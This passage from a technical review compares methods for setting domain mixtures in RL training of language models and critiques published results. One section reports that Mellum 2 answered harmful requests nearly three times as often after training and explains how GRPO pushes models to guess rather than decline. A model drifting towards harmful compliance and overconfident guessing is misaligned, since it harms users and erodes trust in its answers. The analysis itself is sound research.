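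The AIME lead over equal shares is 3.3 points, or one problem. The standard deviations in the table describe single test runs, and an average over many runs varies less. If the equal-shares score is an average of 20 runs, its standard error is about 1.2 points, or about 1.7 with ten runs. The lead would then be roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive. But these deviations mostly reflect chance in sampling answers. Training adds a separate source of chance, and the team trained only two copies of each model it describes in detail.

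MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so a 1.2-point gap there is less likely to be due to chance than the same gap on AIME, even though the team ran the test only once. Both rejected mixtures scored slightly below the untrained model on MMLU-Pro.

Oddly, the mixture with the most code did worst on code. Pardinas and colleagues read this as a sign that the other three domains help with programming. Repetition is another possible cause. If the run lasted the usual 250 steps, a 50% share means about two passes over the coding problems, compared with one pass at 25%. But two passes is few compared with the 15 that *When Domains Interact* used, so help from the other domains seems the better explanation. The experiment doesn't show which domain helped, because it removed all three at once.

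The four benchmarks also don't test instruction following, logic puzzles or function calling, where a narrow mixture should hurt performance most. We therefore don't know how much worse the mathematics-and-code model became in these domains, which were missing from its training. The team calls its mixture a practical configuration rather than a unique optimum, and the table supports little more than that.

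### Mathematics against general reasoning

In *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested how to divide the training data between mathematics and questions from fields such as law, economics, history and physics. They applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and drew on 588,645 questions with checkable answers. The table groups their seven benchmarks into two mathematics tests and five general ones, with averages calculated from the published scores.

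| Blend | Share of mathematics | Five general tests | Two mathematics tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 45.0 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| General questions only | 0% | 49.2 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| In proportion to dataset size | 33% | 50.5 | 68.5 | 55.7 |
| "More general" | 34% | 52.8 | 71.3 | 58.1 |
| "More mathematics" | 66% | 51.7 | 72.7 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics only | 100% | 51.2 | 74.3 | 57.8 |

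Akter and colleagues recommend the "more general" blend, which contains two general questions for each mathematics problem, and report that it beats mathematics alone by up to 1.61 points. That figure matches the blend's average lead on the five general tests, but its average lead across all seven tests is 0.3 points.

Two other rows cast doubt on the whole ranking. The datasets were already about two-thirds general questions, so sampling in proportion to size produced nearly the same blend as the one the team designed. No dataset's share differs by more than 0.4 percentage points between the two blends, yet their averages differ by 2.5 points. Unless the two runs differed in some way the paper doesn't mention, that gap shows how much the result changes when a developer trains on the same mixture twice. The averages of all four blends that contain mathematics fall within that 2.5-point range.

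The team averaged three test runs for each score but used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Greedy runs give nearly the same answers, so averaging them removes little noise.

Training on general questions alone was probably worse than the alternatives, since it trailed three of the four other blends by more than four points. Even on the general tests, it scored 2.1 points below mathematics-only training. Response length also changed by more than noise would easily explain. The mathematics-only model used an average of 639 tokens for a correct answer to a general question, while the "more general" model used 385. On mathematics, the averages were closer, at 731 and 622. A model trained only on mathematics seems to keep writing long derivations for questions that don't need them.

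The choice of dataset within a domain mattered more than the ratio between domains. Before blending anything, the team trained a separate model on each dataset for 250 steps:

| Training data | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 74.2 |
| NuminaMath (collected problems) | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| PersonaSkill-Math (synthetic problems) | 77.2 | 54.0 |
| MMLU training questions | 22.0 | 69.8 |

Two mathematics datasets, NuminaMath and PersonaSkill-Math, gave nearly equal gains in mathematics, but one barely changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the other lowered it by 20 points. The drop probably comes from answer format rather than forgotten knowledge. MMLU answers had to give both the option letter and its text in a set format, and a model trained only on problems with numerical answers may stop producing that format. The MMLU score was back at 74.2 with the mathematics-only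 blend, 51% of which was PersonaSkill-Math. Narrow training was most harmful when all the prompts came from one source, and adding a second source in the same domain was enough to prevent that harm.

These single-dataset scores were a poor guide to blending. When Akter and colleagues weighted each dataset by how well it had done alone, the average was 57.0, no better than the other blends. They also rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open questions so that the model would not be rewarded for lucky guesses, and the average rose by 1.2 points. The reasoning is sound, but the gain is only half the difference in score between their two nearly identical blends.

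### Mathematics, code and puzzles in every combination

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model on every combination of mathematics, code and puzzles. They used 20,000 mathematics problems (half of them Countdown games), 12,000 coding problems and 7,800 puzzles. Most of the puzzles were Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out who is lying. If they pooled these datasets, the three-domain mixture was about 50% mathematics, 30% code and 20% puzzles.

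The last column, which is not in the paper, averages four of the seven tests: MATH500, HumanEval and MBPP (two sets of short programming tasks), and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles).

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | All seven tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 | 54.7 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 | 57.5 |
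| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 61.4 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 63.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that combining domains generally improves overall performance. Their full mixture has the highest average across seven tests, by 5.7 points, but most of that lead comes from two games, Countdown and Knights and Knaves. The untrained model scored 1% on Countdown and 18% on Knights and Knaves, and training on each game raised the score on that game by at least 50 points. Any mixture that contains both games therefore has an advantage on an average that includes both tests.

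The four-test column leaves out the two games and AIME 2024. On AIME 2024, the model trained on the full mixture solved seven of 30 problems, and the others solved between two and five. On the remaining four tests, the full mixture leads by 1.4 points, and training on puzzles alone does about as well as training on any pair of domains. There is only weak evidence, then, that training on all three domains improves a model on tasks it wasn't directly trained on.

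The average puzzle score fell from 62.0 with puzzles alone to 55.2 with code added and 49.7 with all three domains. Li and colleagues think puzzles require a high degree of specialisation. A simpler explanation is that the training settings differed. Runs on puzzles alone were allowed 25 passes over the data, while any mixture that included mathematics was allowed only 12. Runs with mathematics also had twice the response limit and eight rollouts per prompt instead of five. The drop may therefore reflect less practice rather than interference, like the shortfall in instruction following that Wu, Yang and colleagues found in joint training.

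Training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered the model's average coding score by 22.6 points. The whole fall came from HumanEval, where the score dropped from 70.1 to 25.0, while MBPP stayed at 64.8. A model that had forgotten how to program would have done worse on both. MBPP prompts included three worked examples and HumanEval prompts had none, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in the expected form unless an example showed it how.

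In another experiment, the same team took a model trained on Knights and Knaves logic puzzles and changed only the template around each test question. The model scored 51.8 on MBPP, a programming benchmark, with the template used in training, 64.4 with Qwen's usual chat template, and 3.0 with the template for base models. A developer who saw only the last score could wrongly conclude that training on logic puzzles destroys programming ability.

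Adding code to the mixture brought the HumanEval score back to 78.7. Even if format caused the collapse, including some prompts from each important domain is an easy way to keep the model answering in the right format. Coding made up perhaps 30% of that mixture, and the team did not test whether a smaller share would have worked.

### How the starting model changes the result

All the combinations in the table started from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues repeated the single-domain runs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, some effects reversed.

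| Test | Base model | Base, after code | Instruct model | Instruct, after code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| Countdown | 1.1 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Knights and Knaves | 17.9 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.3 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 32.1 |

Training on code lowered the base model's mathematics score and raised the instruct model's. The team found that the base model formatted its outputs inconsistently, which prevented the test from extracting an answer.

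The ZebraLogic results support the same conclusion. The base model's score rose from 0.3 to 31.2 after training only on code, probably because it could already solve these logic puzzles and learned from the coding prompts how to present an answer. The instruct model scored 31.5 before any reinforcement learning, and code training added less than a point.

Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning reduced losses on other tasks but did not always prevent them. Training on Countdown alone cut the base model's coding average from 67.5 to 29.6, but the instruct model's only from 72.9 to 70.5. However, training on a set of logic grids cut the instruct model's Countdown score from 24.4 to 2.5. Li and colleagues found that the score rose at first during that run and then fell, which they attributed to overfitting to the grids' fixed format.

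Most developers fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning, so results from instruct models are a better guide for them than results from base models. When a base model is trained on one domain, much of the apparent gain or loss in other domains comes from learning to answer in a usable form.

### Which domains need practice of their own

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested how training on some domains affects performance on others, using Guru, a collection of about 92,000 problems in six domains. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains. They improved much at logic, simulation (predicting what a process will do) and questions about tables only when the training included problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to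 pretraining data, which contains far more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three domains.

The other studies mostly fit this pattern. Li and colleagues found that training on 7,800 puzzles, with no mathematics, raised the MATH500 score from 56.4 to 67.6. That was nearly three-quarters of the gain from training on 20,000 mathematics problems, which raised it to 72.0. Mathematics training helped much less with puzzles. It raised the Knights and Knaves score from 17.9 to 26.4, while puzzle training raised it to 89.3. In *To Mix or To Merge*, tool use likewise barely improved without training on it.

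Pretraining exposure may explain this pattern, but its effect is hard to separate from that of answer format. Puzzle and table tasks often require answers in an unusual layout, which a model won't learn from mathematics problems however well it reasons. The cause matters less than the pattern when choosing shares. A domain that was rare in pretraining needs a place in the mixture, while cutting mathematics from 50% to 40% is unlikely to hurt performance much.

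### Shares that developers disclose with a reason

Developers sometimes publish and explain the share of each domain without publishing the experiment behind it. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, did this for Mellum 2, a model that uses 2.5 billion of its 12 billion parameters for each token. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version, which reasons first.

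| Domain | Instruct mixture | Thinking mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 22% | 22% |
| Mathematics | 23% | 28% |
| Agentic tool use | 14% | 12% |
| Instruction following | 19% | 21% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 13% | 13% |
| Knowledge (multiple choice) | 9% | 4% |

The JetBrains team gave knowledge questions the smallest share because it had "observed that excessive MCQA [multiple-choice question answering] exposure can hurt instruction-following quality". The report gives no scores for a mixture with more of them, so readers can't tell what share counts as "excessive". The effect is plausible, since a multiple-choice verifier rewards a single option and ignores the rest of the response. It also fits Akter and colleagues' run on MMLU training questions alone, which badly damaged mathematics performance. However, the joint stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 was more than half multiple-choice without apparent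 harm.

The percentages describe pools of about 260,000 prompts, and neither run used its whole pool. The Instruct run used 128,000 prompts (500 steps of 256), and the Thinking run used 25,600 (100 steps). If sampling followed the shares, the Instruct model trained on about 11,000 knowledge questions and the Thinking model on about 1,000. JetBrains averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so short multiple-choice answers would count for even less in training than their share of the prompts.

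The Thinking mixture differs in difficulty as well as in shares. JetBrains replaced some of the mathematics problems with a harder set and increased the total from 60,000 to 72,000 problems. Comparing the two models cannot show which of these changes mattered, because they were made together and the models also started from different weights.

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on several domains jointly with fixed shares, and Pardinas and colleagues cite it as an example of a static mixture. Other developers have since reused parts of its data. ServiceNow took its instruction-following prompts from a set used for Olmo 3, and JetBrains took the tool-free mathematics in both of its mixtures from Olmo 3's releases. If two developers arrive at similar shares, they may therefore have drawn on a common source rather than reached the same judgement independently.

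### What happens to behaviour that the mixture never rewards

Safety had no share of Mellum 2's reinforcement learning mixture, although the model's supervised data included refusals of harmful requests. Kojic and colleagues tested the Instruct model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 43.1 | 66.3 |
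| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 29.9 | 41.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| BS-Bench (noticing false premises) | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| HarmBench (harmful responses, lower is better) | 8.4 | 23.1 |

Every practised skill improved, though knowledge barely improved. The rate of harmful responses nearly tripled, and the model became worse at noticing when a question rests on a false premise. It also complied with 81.2% of safe requests that merely look dangerous, up from 78.3%. Together, these changes suggest that the model became generally more inclined to answer. The lack of safety prompts in training is the likely cause, but this is unproven because no control run included them.

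Such a shift would follow from how GRPO computes advantages. If every training problem has an answer, a response that declines to answer always earns zero, just like a wrong one. Whenever another rollout in the group is correct, the refusal gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. Because guesses are sometimes correct, training pushes the model towards guessing.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard training reduced a model's refusals to answer by more than 80%. They then built mathematics problems that cannot be solved, for example because a necessary fact is missing, and rewarded the model for admitting that it didn't know. When these problems made up 10% of the training data, the model regained much of its tendency to refuse and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

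Unanswerable questions are one of the clearer cases in which a small share of the mixture has a large effect, probably because no other domain teaches a model to say that a question has no answer. Mathematics, by contrast, gets indirect help from science, code and puzzles. Adding unanswerable questions only helps if the model still declines sometimes. If it declines 5% of the time, about 34% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one refusal to reinforce. If it never declines, no group will, and the extra prompts only use up computation. Developers would therefore do better to include such prompts from the start than to add them after the model has stopped declining.

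A 10% share that works for mathematics might not work elsewhere. Missing facts are easy to define in a mathematics problem, but a question about law or medicine can be partly answerable. A model could also learn to recognise the style of the altered problems without learning to notice what is missing.

### How much a mixture experiment can measure

Akter and colleagues' two near-identical blends differed by 2.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points between runs of the same mixture. This is a crude estimate from a single pair, but most papers don't provide even that. At this level of variation, a developer would need about 24 runs of each mixture to detect a true difference of one point at two standard errors, three runs to detect a difference of three points, and only one to detect the 20-point losses from training on a single dataset.

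The published evidence shows fairly convincingly what goes wrong when a mixture leaves out a whole domain or relies on a single source. It can't show whether mathematics should have a 35% or a 40% share, and some of the six candidate mixtures that Pardinas and colleagues considered were that close together.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the results, because domains peak at different steps. Pardinas and colleagues saved a model every 50 steps from step 150 and kept the one with the best average validation accuracy over the five domains. In Li and colleagues' run on mathematics and puzzles, the HumanEval score rose slightly before it collapsed, so an earlier checkpoint would have made the same mixture look harmless. A fair comparison would report each mixture's results over the whole run, or at least choose every checkpoint by the same rule.

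Results from Qwen models are harder to interpret because these models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewards unrelated to correctness often did not improve Llama and OLMo models. Qwen2.5-Math already had useful behaviours, such as reasoning in code, and almost any reinforcement learning made them more frequent.

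When general questions or logic puzzles raise a Qwen model's mathematics score by 11 points or more, as in the transfer results above, the content of the training may therefore have had little to do with the gain. Comparing two mixtures removes some of the problem, since any gain unrelated to content would be the same in both runs, but it doesn't show how much the model learned from either domain. A run with random rewards on the same prompts would show that, but neither Akter and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report one. Apriel-Reasoner started from a different family of models, which is another reason to give its comparison more weight than its small AIME differences alone would justify.

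## Choosing the shares by algorithm

Hand tuning usually means trying a few mixtures once each and keeping the one that scores best. Researchers have proposed three kinds of algorithm to replace it. The first trains on many mixtures and uses the results to predict the best one. The second measures something about each domain, such as accuracy, and converts it into a share. The third changes the shares while the model trains. Apriel-Reasoner's sampler only keeps training at the shares its developers chose, so it is not one of these.

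The tests of the first two approaches below used vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A developer of a text model could follow the same procedures but couldn't copy the resulting shares.

### Predicting the best mixture from trial runs

Suppose a developer has two domains, mathematics and chat, and trains the same model three times with different shares. The scores here are invented.

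| Share of mathematics | Mathematics score | Chat score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 50% | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 80% | 62 | 44 | 53 |

Exactly one quadratic curve passes through the three averages. If w is the share of mathematics, the curve is

$$\text{score}(w) = 41 + 55w - 50w^2$$

The predicted score peaks at 56.1 when w = 0.55, so the developer would train the final model on 55% mathematics. The predicted gain over the 50% run is only 0.1 points, and the location of the peak depends heavily on noise. If the 80% run had averaged 55 instead of 53, the peak would have moved to 61%.

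Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDoMoDo*, applied this idea to five datasets and Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from Alibaba. The datasets were COCO (finding objects in photographs), LISA (finding the object that a question describes), GeoQAV (geometry), SAT (spatial reasoning) and ScienceQA (school science). The function they fitted was

$$g(w) = b + a^\top w + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top C\, w$$

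Here w is the list of five shares, b is a constant, a holds one number per dataset, and C holds numbers describing how each pair of datasets interacts. Without the last term, the function would be linear, and its optimum would always put everything into one dataset. A linear function also fitted the observed scores poorly.

The procedure had four steps:

1. Train on 31 mixtures. Eleven were basic combinations: each dataset alone, each set of four, and all five equally. Simple formulas, applied to the scores of those runs, supplied the other 20.
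2. Fit the function to 80% of the runs and test it on the rest. Repeat this for five random splits and keep the fit that best predicts its held-out runs.
3. Generate many candidate mixtures near those already tried, and predict a score for each.
4. Train on the candidates with the highest predictions.

Step 2 has little data. Because the shares add up to one, the function has 15 free coefficients, which the fit must estimate from about 25 runs. Keeping the best of five splits also makes the predictions look more accurate than they are.

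The next table gives the accuracy of all 41 models on four benchmarks whose data played no part in training.

| How the mixture was chosen | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic combinations | 11 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 51.5 |
| Simple formulas | 20 | 44.7 | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| Fitted function | 10 | 48.2 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

The fitted function was good at avoiding bad mixtures, and its worst choice did about as well as the median mixture from the formulas. But it didn't find the best mixture. Liang and colleagues report a gain of 5.24 points over equal shares, but their results table shows that this gain came from a simple formula that gives more weight to datasets whose removal lowered the score. The best mixture from the fitted function gained 4.95 points, while equal shares of four datasets, without COCO, gained 5.37.

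All of these gains may be overstated, because the baseline run, with equal shares of all five datasets, did unusually badly. Of the 35 other runs that combined datasets, 33 beat it. The winning formula, applied to the published scores, gives shares between 13% and 25%, not far from 20% each. Such a small change could account for a five-point gain, but an unlucky baseline run seems at least as likely. Repeating the equal-shares run a few times would have settled the question and taken little compute compared with the other 40 runs.

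### Setting shares from measured statistics

A cheaper method needs no trial mixtures. The developer measures a statistic s for each domain, such as the average response length, and sets the share of domain d to

$$r_d = \frac{s_d^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_j s_j^{\,\alpha}}$$

The exponent α controls how strongly the statistic affects each domain's share. All shares are equal when α is zero, shares are proportional to the statistic when α is one, and domains with lower values get larger shares when α is negative.

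In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested rules of this kind on five categories of image questions: charts, science and mathematics (STEM), spatial tasks, general knowledge, and locating or counting objects. They first trained a model on 100,000 examples with equal shares, then measured its accuracy and reasoning length in each category. They also calculated the average image size. For each statistic, they picked the exponent that made the largest share 1.6 times the smallest.

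The exponents had to be small because reasoning length varies so much between categories. The team's single-category models wrote an average of 1,983 words of reasoning for spatial tasks and 76 for knowledge questions, a ratio of 26. An exponent of 0.144 reduces that ratio to 1.6, which gave spatial tasks about 23% of the prompts and knowledge questions 15%. The team also tried the inverse rule, with an exponent of −0.144. With the same lengths, it would give knowledge questions about 26% and spatial tasks about 16%. One reason to prefer the inverse rule is that long responses already take up most of the computation, but the main comparison of rules doesn't include a score for the inverse.

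The gains below are in points over the starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, averaged over the benchmarks for all five categories.

| Rule | Largest share | Smallest share | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20% each | 20% each | 5.8 |
| More for low accuracy (α = 0.475) | Spatial, 27% | STEM, 17% | 5.2 |
| More for large images (α = 0.443) | Locating and counting, 24% | Spatial, 15% | 5.2 |
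| More for long reasoning (α = 0.144) | Charts and spatial, about 23% each | Knowledge, 15% | 4.8 |
| No knowledge questions | 25% for each of the others | Knowledge, 0% | 4.9 |

Equal shares won by 0.6 to 1.0 points. They would also have won if each category had counted equally, so the ranking doesn't depend on some categories having more benchmarks than others.

The results within categories are harder to explain. The accuracy rule raised the share of spatial tasks from 20% to 27%, yet the gain on spatial benchmarks fell from 5.6 points to 4.3. Removing knowledge questions from training left the gain on knowledge benchmarks almost unchanged, at 1.9 points instead of 1.8. Perhaps the amount of training didn't limit performance in these categories, or perhaps differences of about a point are due to chance. The comparison gives no reason to use any of the rules, but without error margins it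 is only weak evidence that they do harm.

Low accuracy in a category can also have different causes. The model may need practice, the tasks may be too hard for it, or the reference answers may be wrong. More prompts help only in the first case. Wu, Samanta and colleagues had a similar result with text models, where sampling tasks in proportion to gradient size usually did worse than sampling them equally.

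### Changing the shares during training

Both methods described so far produce one fixed mixture. If the best mixture changes as the model improves, a fixed one will be wrong for at least part of the run. Bandit algorithms avoid this by continually updating the shares. They are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of slot machines has to divide plays between those that have paid well and those the gambler has rarely tried but that might pay better.

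Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, treat each source and difficulty level of training data as a machine. The payoff is the average size of the advantages, ignoring their sign, on the theory that large advantages mean the model still has much to learn. Training starts with equal shares and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts according to the current shares, generate rollouts and compute their advantages as usual.
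2. For each domain d, average the absolute values of its latest 300 advantages. Call the result L_d.
3. Add a bonus for domains that have had few prompts. If n_d is the number of prompts so far from domain d and n is the total, the score is

$$S_d = L_d + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log (n + 1)}{n_d + 1}}$$

4. Set each domain's new share in proportion to exp(S_d/τ), where τ is 0.1 by default, and update the model.

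With binary rewards, if a fraction p of a group's rollouts pass, the average absolute advantage is 2√(p(1−p)), twice the multiplier that Bay and Yearick derived. This score is 1 when half the rollouts pass and 0 when all or none do, so the algorithm favours domains where the model succeeds about half the time. If the grader is reliable, that is a reasonable proxy for how fast the model is learning, which the algorithm doesn't measure.

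The next table shows the score for each of the three domains in the earlier invented batch, with eight rollouts per prompt and the same bonus for every domain.

| Domain | Pass rate early | L | Share | Pass rate later | L | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.93 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 0.42 | 7% |
| Instruction following | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1% |
| Code | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.67 | 92% |

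The shares follow the model's progress, but at the default τ they swing from almost all mathematics to almost all code. The bonus corrects this slowly. After 10,000 prompts, code's bonus would make up the early gap only if fewer than about 35 of those prompts had been code. A higher τ would make the shares more even.

Wang, Cui and colleagues tested the method with GRPO on text-only logic problems from several sources and at several levels of difficulty. They report that the model learned faster and scored higher at the end than under uniform sampling. Logic problems suit the method because a program checks all the answers and the difficulty levels form a natural progression. The result is much less informative about a mixture of mathematics, code and chat.

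The score would probably be misleading for two kinds of data. If a model guesses at true-or-false questions, it passes about half the time, so the domain gets close to the maximum score even if the model learns nothing. The second kind is data graded by a reward model. GRPO rescales the reward model's scores, so the average absolute advantage stays at about 0.8 if those scores follow a bell curve. In the later stage of the example, a chat domain graded this way would get a larger share than code, even if the differences between its scores were mostly noise.

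*FEAST* (2026) assigns shares to groups of prompts that draw on the same capability, rather than to whole domains. It discovers these groups and revises their priorities during training. It argues that dataset labels are a poor guide, because different domains can use the same skill and prompts within one domain can differ in how much the model learns from them. This approach also addresses a weakness in scoring whole domains. A domain that the model has nearly mastered gets a low score, and so does one in which half the prompts are too easy and half are too hard, although the two need different treatment.

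Changing the mixture during training can itself hurt performance. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model, with 107 million parameters, on synthetic logic problems. With the same total number of problems, mixing all difficulty levels throughout training worked better than moving from easy to hard in three blocks, and three blocks worked better than six. They explain that each new block can overwrite earlier skills and that the model uses part of its training to adapt to the change.

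This seems to conflict with DUMP's success, but the schedules in the later experiment switched at fixed points, whether or not the model was ready, and dropped the earlier problems entirely. A bandit algorithm responds to the model's results and keeps some chance of returning to every domain. At the default τ that chance can be very small, so forgetting could still be a problem. A minimum share for each domain would be a simple precaution.

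### Costs, scale and the choice of target

Trial runs use by far the most compute of the three methods. Thirty-one runs the size of the joint run in *To Mix or To Merge* would take about 312,000 GPU hours. Profiling needs one short run, or none for image size. A bandit algorithm adds almost no compute, because GRPO already computes the advantages it uses.

A developer could save compute by making the trial runs on a smaller model. This assumes that the best mixture for a small model is also best for a large one, which Liang and colleagues did not test, since they used the same model throughout. They note that in pretraining, where this shortcut is common, shares learned on one model often fail to transfer to others. In Ai2's work on Tulu 3, too, the mixture that suited the smaller models was not the best one for the largest. Statistics from a profiling run may not transfer either. Sarch and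 colleagues say they profiled Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model than the one on which they tested the rules.

No algorithm can determine which skills the developer should value. In the invented example with mathematics and chat, the best share of mathematics was 55% when both scores counted equally. If mathematics counted twice as much, the same three runs would give a best share of 65%.

The choice of target mattered a great deal in *MoDoMoDo*. Judging by its published scores, each benchmark counted in proportion to its number of questions, so two tests about charts and infographics made up nearly three-quarters of the target. The mixture behind the 5.24-point gain scored 9.5 points higher than equal shares on the chart test, but 0.8 points lower on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. On the tasks used in training, all ten mixtures from the fitted function did worse than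 equal shares, mainly because of lower scores on LISA. The function did not account for LISA scores because they were not part of the target.

Bandit algorithms and rules based on statistics don't use target benchmarks, so the developer's priorities affect the mix only through the choice of domains and any limits on their shares. For example, DUMP's score gives a logic puzzle and a safety prompt the same priority if the model passes both equally often. A developer who cares more about one must add a weight or a minimum share by hand.

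## Adding instruction following and general chat

Instruction following and general chat can't be graded as directly as mathematics. In instruction following, constraint checks test whether a response meets the stated requirements, but they don't measure the quality of the answer. General chat has no correct answer, so a reward model can only predict what people would prefer.

The table shows one prompt of each kind. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) give the first in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, and Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the second in *Where and What to Reward?*

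| | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How far should a flower shop cut its price to earn the most? Use "interview" at least five times, write at least 972 words, include four given keywords and highlight at least six passages. | "Could you recommend some affordable accommodations in Hong Kong?" |
| Grader | One program for each of the four constraints | A reward model that returns a single number |
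| What earns a high reward | Meeting all four constraints | Resembling the responses that people preferred in the reward model's training data |
| What the grader can miss | Whether the answer is right (a cut of 19.6 yuan) | Whether the hotels exist |

### What reasoning practice does to instruction following

Instruction following may need its own share of the mixture because training on reasoning can weaken it. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MathIF and tested 23 reasoning models on it. Each of its 420 prompts is a mathematics problem with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. Qwen3-14B, the best at following instructions, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the prompts, and most models solved fewer problems when the constraints were present.

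The team also trained four base models on mathematics to see how their instruction following changed. The table gives the percentage of MathIF prompts on which each model met every constraint.

| Starting model | Before | Supervised training on long solutions | The same, then RL | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
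| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning makes models more intelligent and less obedient, but their evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning. When it followed supervised training, reinforcement learning changed the result by at most three prompts. Used alone, it caused a clear drop only in Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell from 67 prompts to 44, while the other three models lost between two and eight. All four models followed instructions so poorly at the start that their scores had little room to fall.

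The comparison of the 23 models doesn't show a trade-off either. The eight that solved the most problems without constraints also met the constraints most often.

The length of the reasoning seems to explain the decline in instruction following better than reasoning skill does. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on response length. Before training, the model met every constraint on 72 prompts. After training, it did so on 80 with a 1,000-token limit and on 60 with an 8,000-token limit. Average mathematics accuracy was 28.7% with the short limit and 39.8% with the long one. In another test, they repeated the constraint at the end of the model's reasoning. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A reminder wouldn't help a model that had lost the ability to follow the constraint, so the model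 had probably lost track of it.

Later evidence is mixed. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that training instruct models of 3 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics changed scores on IFEval and two general tests very little. DeepSeek's reasoning stage also left IFEval scores almost unchanged. These results are compatible with those of MathIF, because most IFEval prompts are simple requests that need little reasoning, so the constraint stays close to the answer. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) describes a conflict between the two skills in models from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families, and examines whether their training is part of the cause.

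The effect of instruction-following training on mathematics may be the bigger concern. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) took a model that had just trained on mathematics and continued training it on instruction-following constraints alone. Instruction following improved, but the mathematics score dropped sharply. The paper also tested GRPO's drift penalty at three strengths. The weaker settings only delayed the drop, while the strongest largely preserved mathematics but gave the smallest gain in instruction following. Training on constraints first didn't solve the problem either, because it left the model with less of the mix of right and wrong attempts that mathematics training needs.

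Both of those schedules drop one domain for a whole stage. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the joint run included 19% instruction following throughout, and the joint model did better on AIME than the mathematics specialist. Keeping both domains in every batch is therefore the obvious thing to try.

Some users also give instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to think in. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that even the best open model it tested followed such instructions less than 25% of the time. A verifier that checks only the final answer can't correct this. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes finding the first point where the reasoning breaks the instruction, rewriting that passage, and training the model on the edit. It reports better compliance with little loss of other skills.

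### How developers build and reward constraint data

Constraint data is easy to make. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from Tulu 3's supervised data and appended constraints from a list of templates, such as "at most N sentences". They used a lookup table to prevent contradictory combinations. The reward was a weighted sum of the constraints that the response met. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

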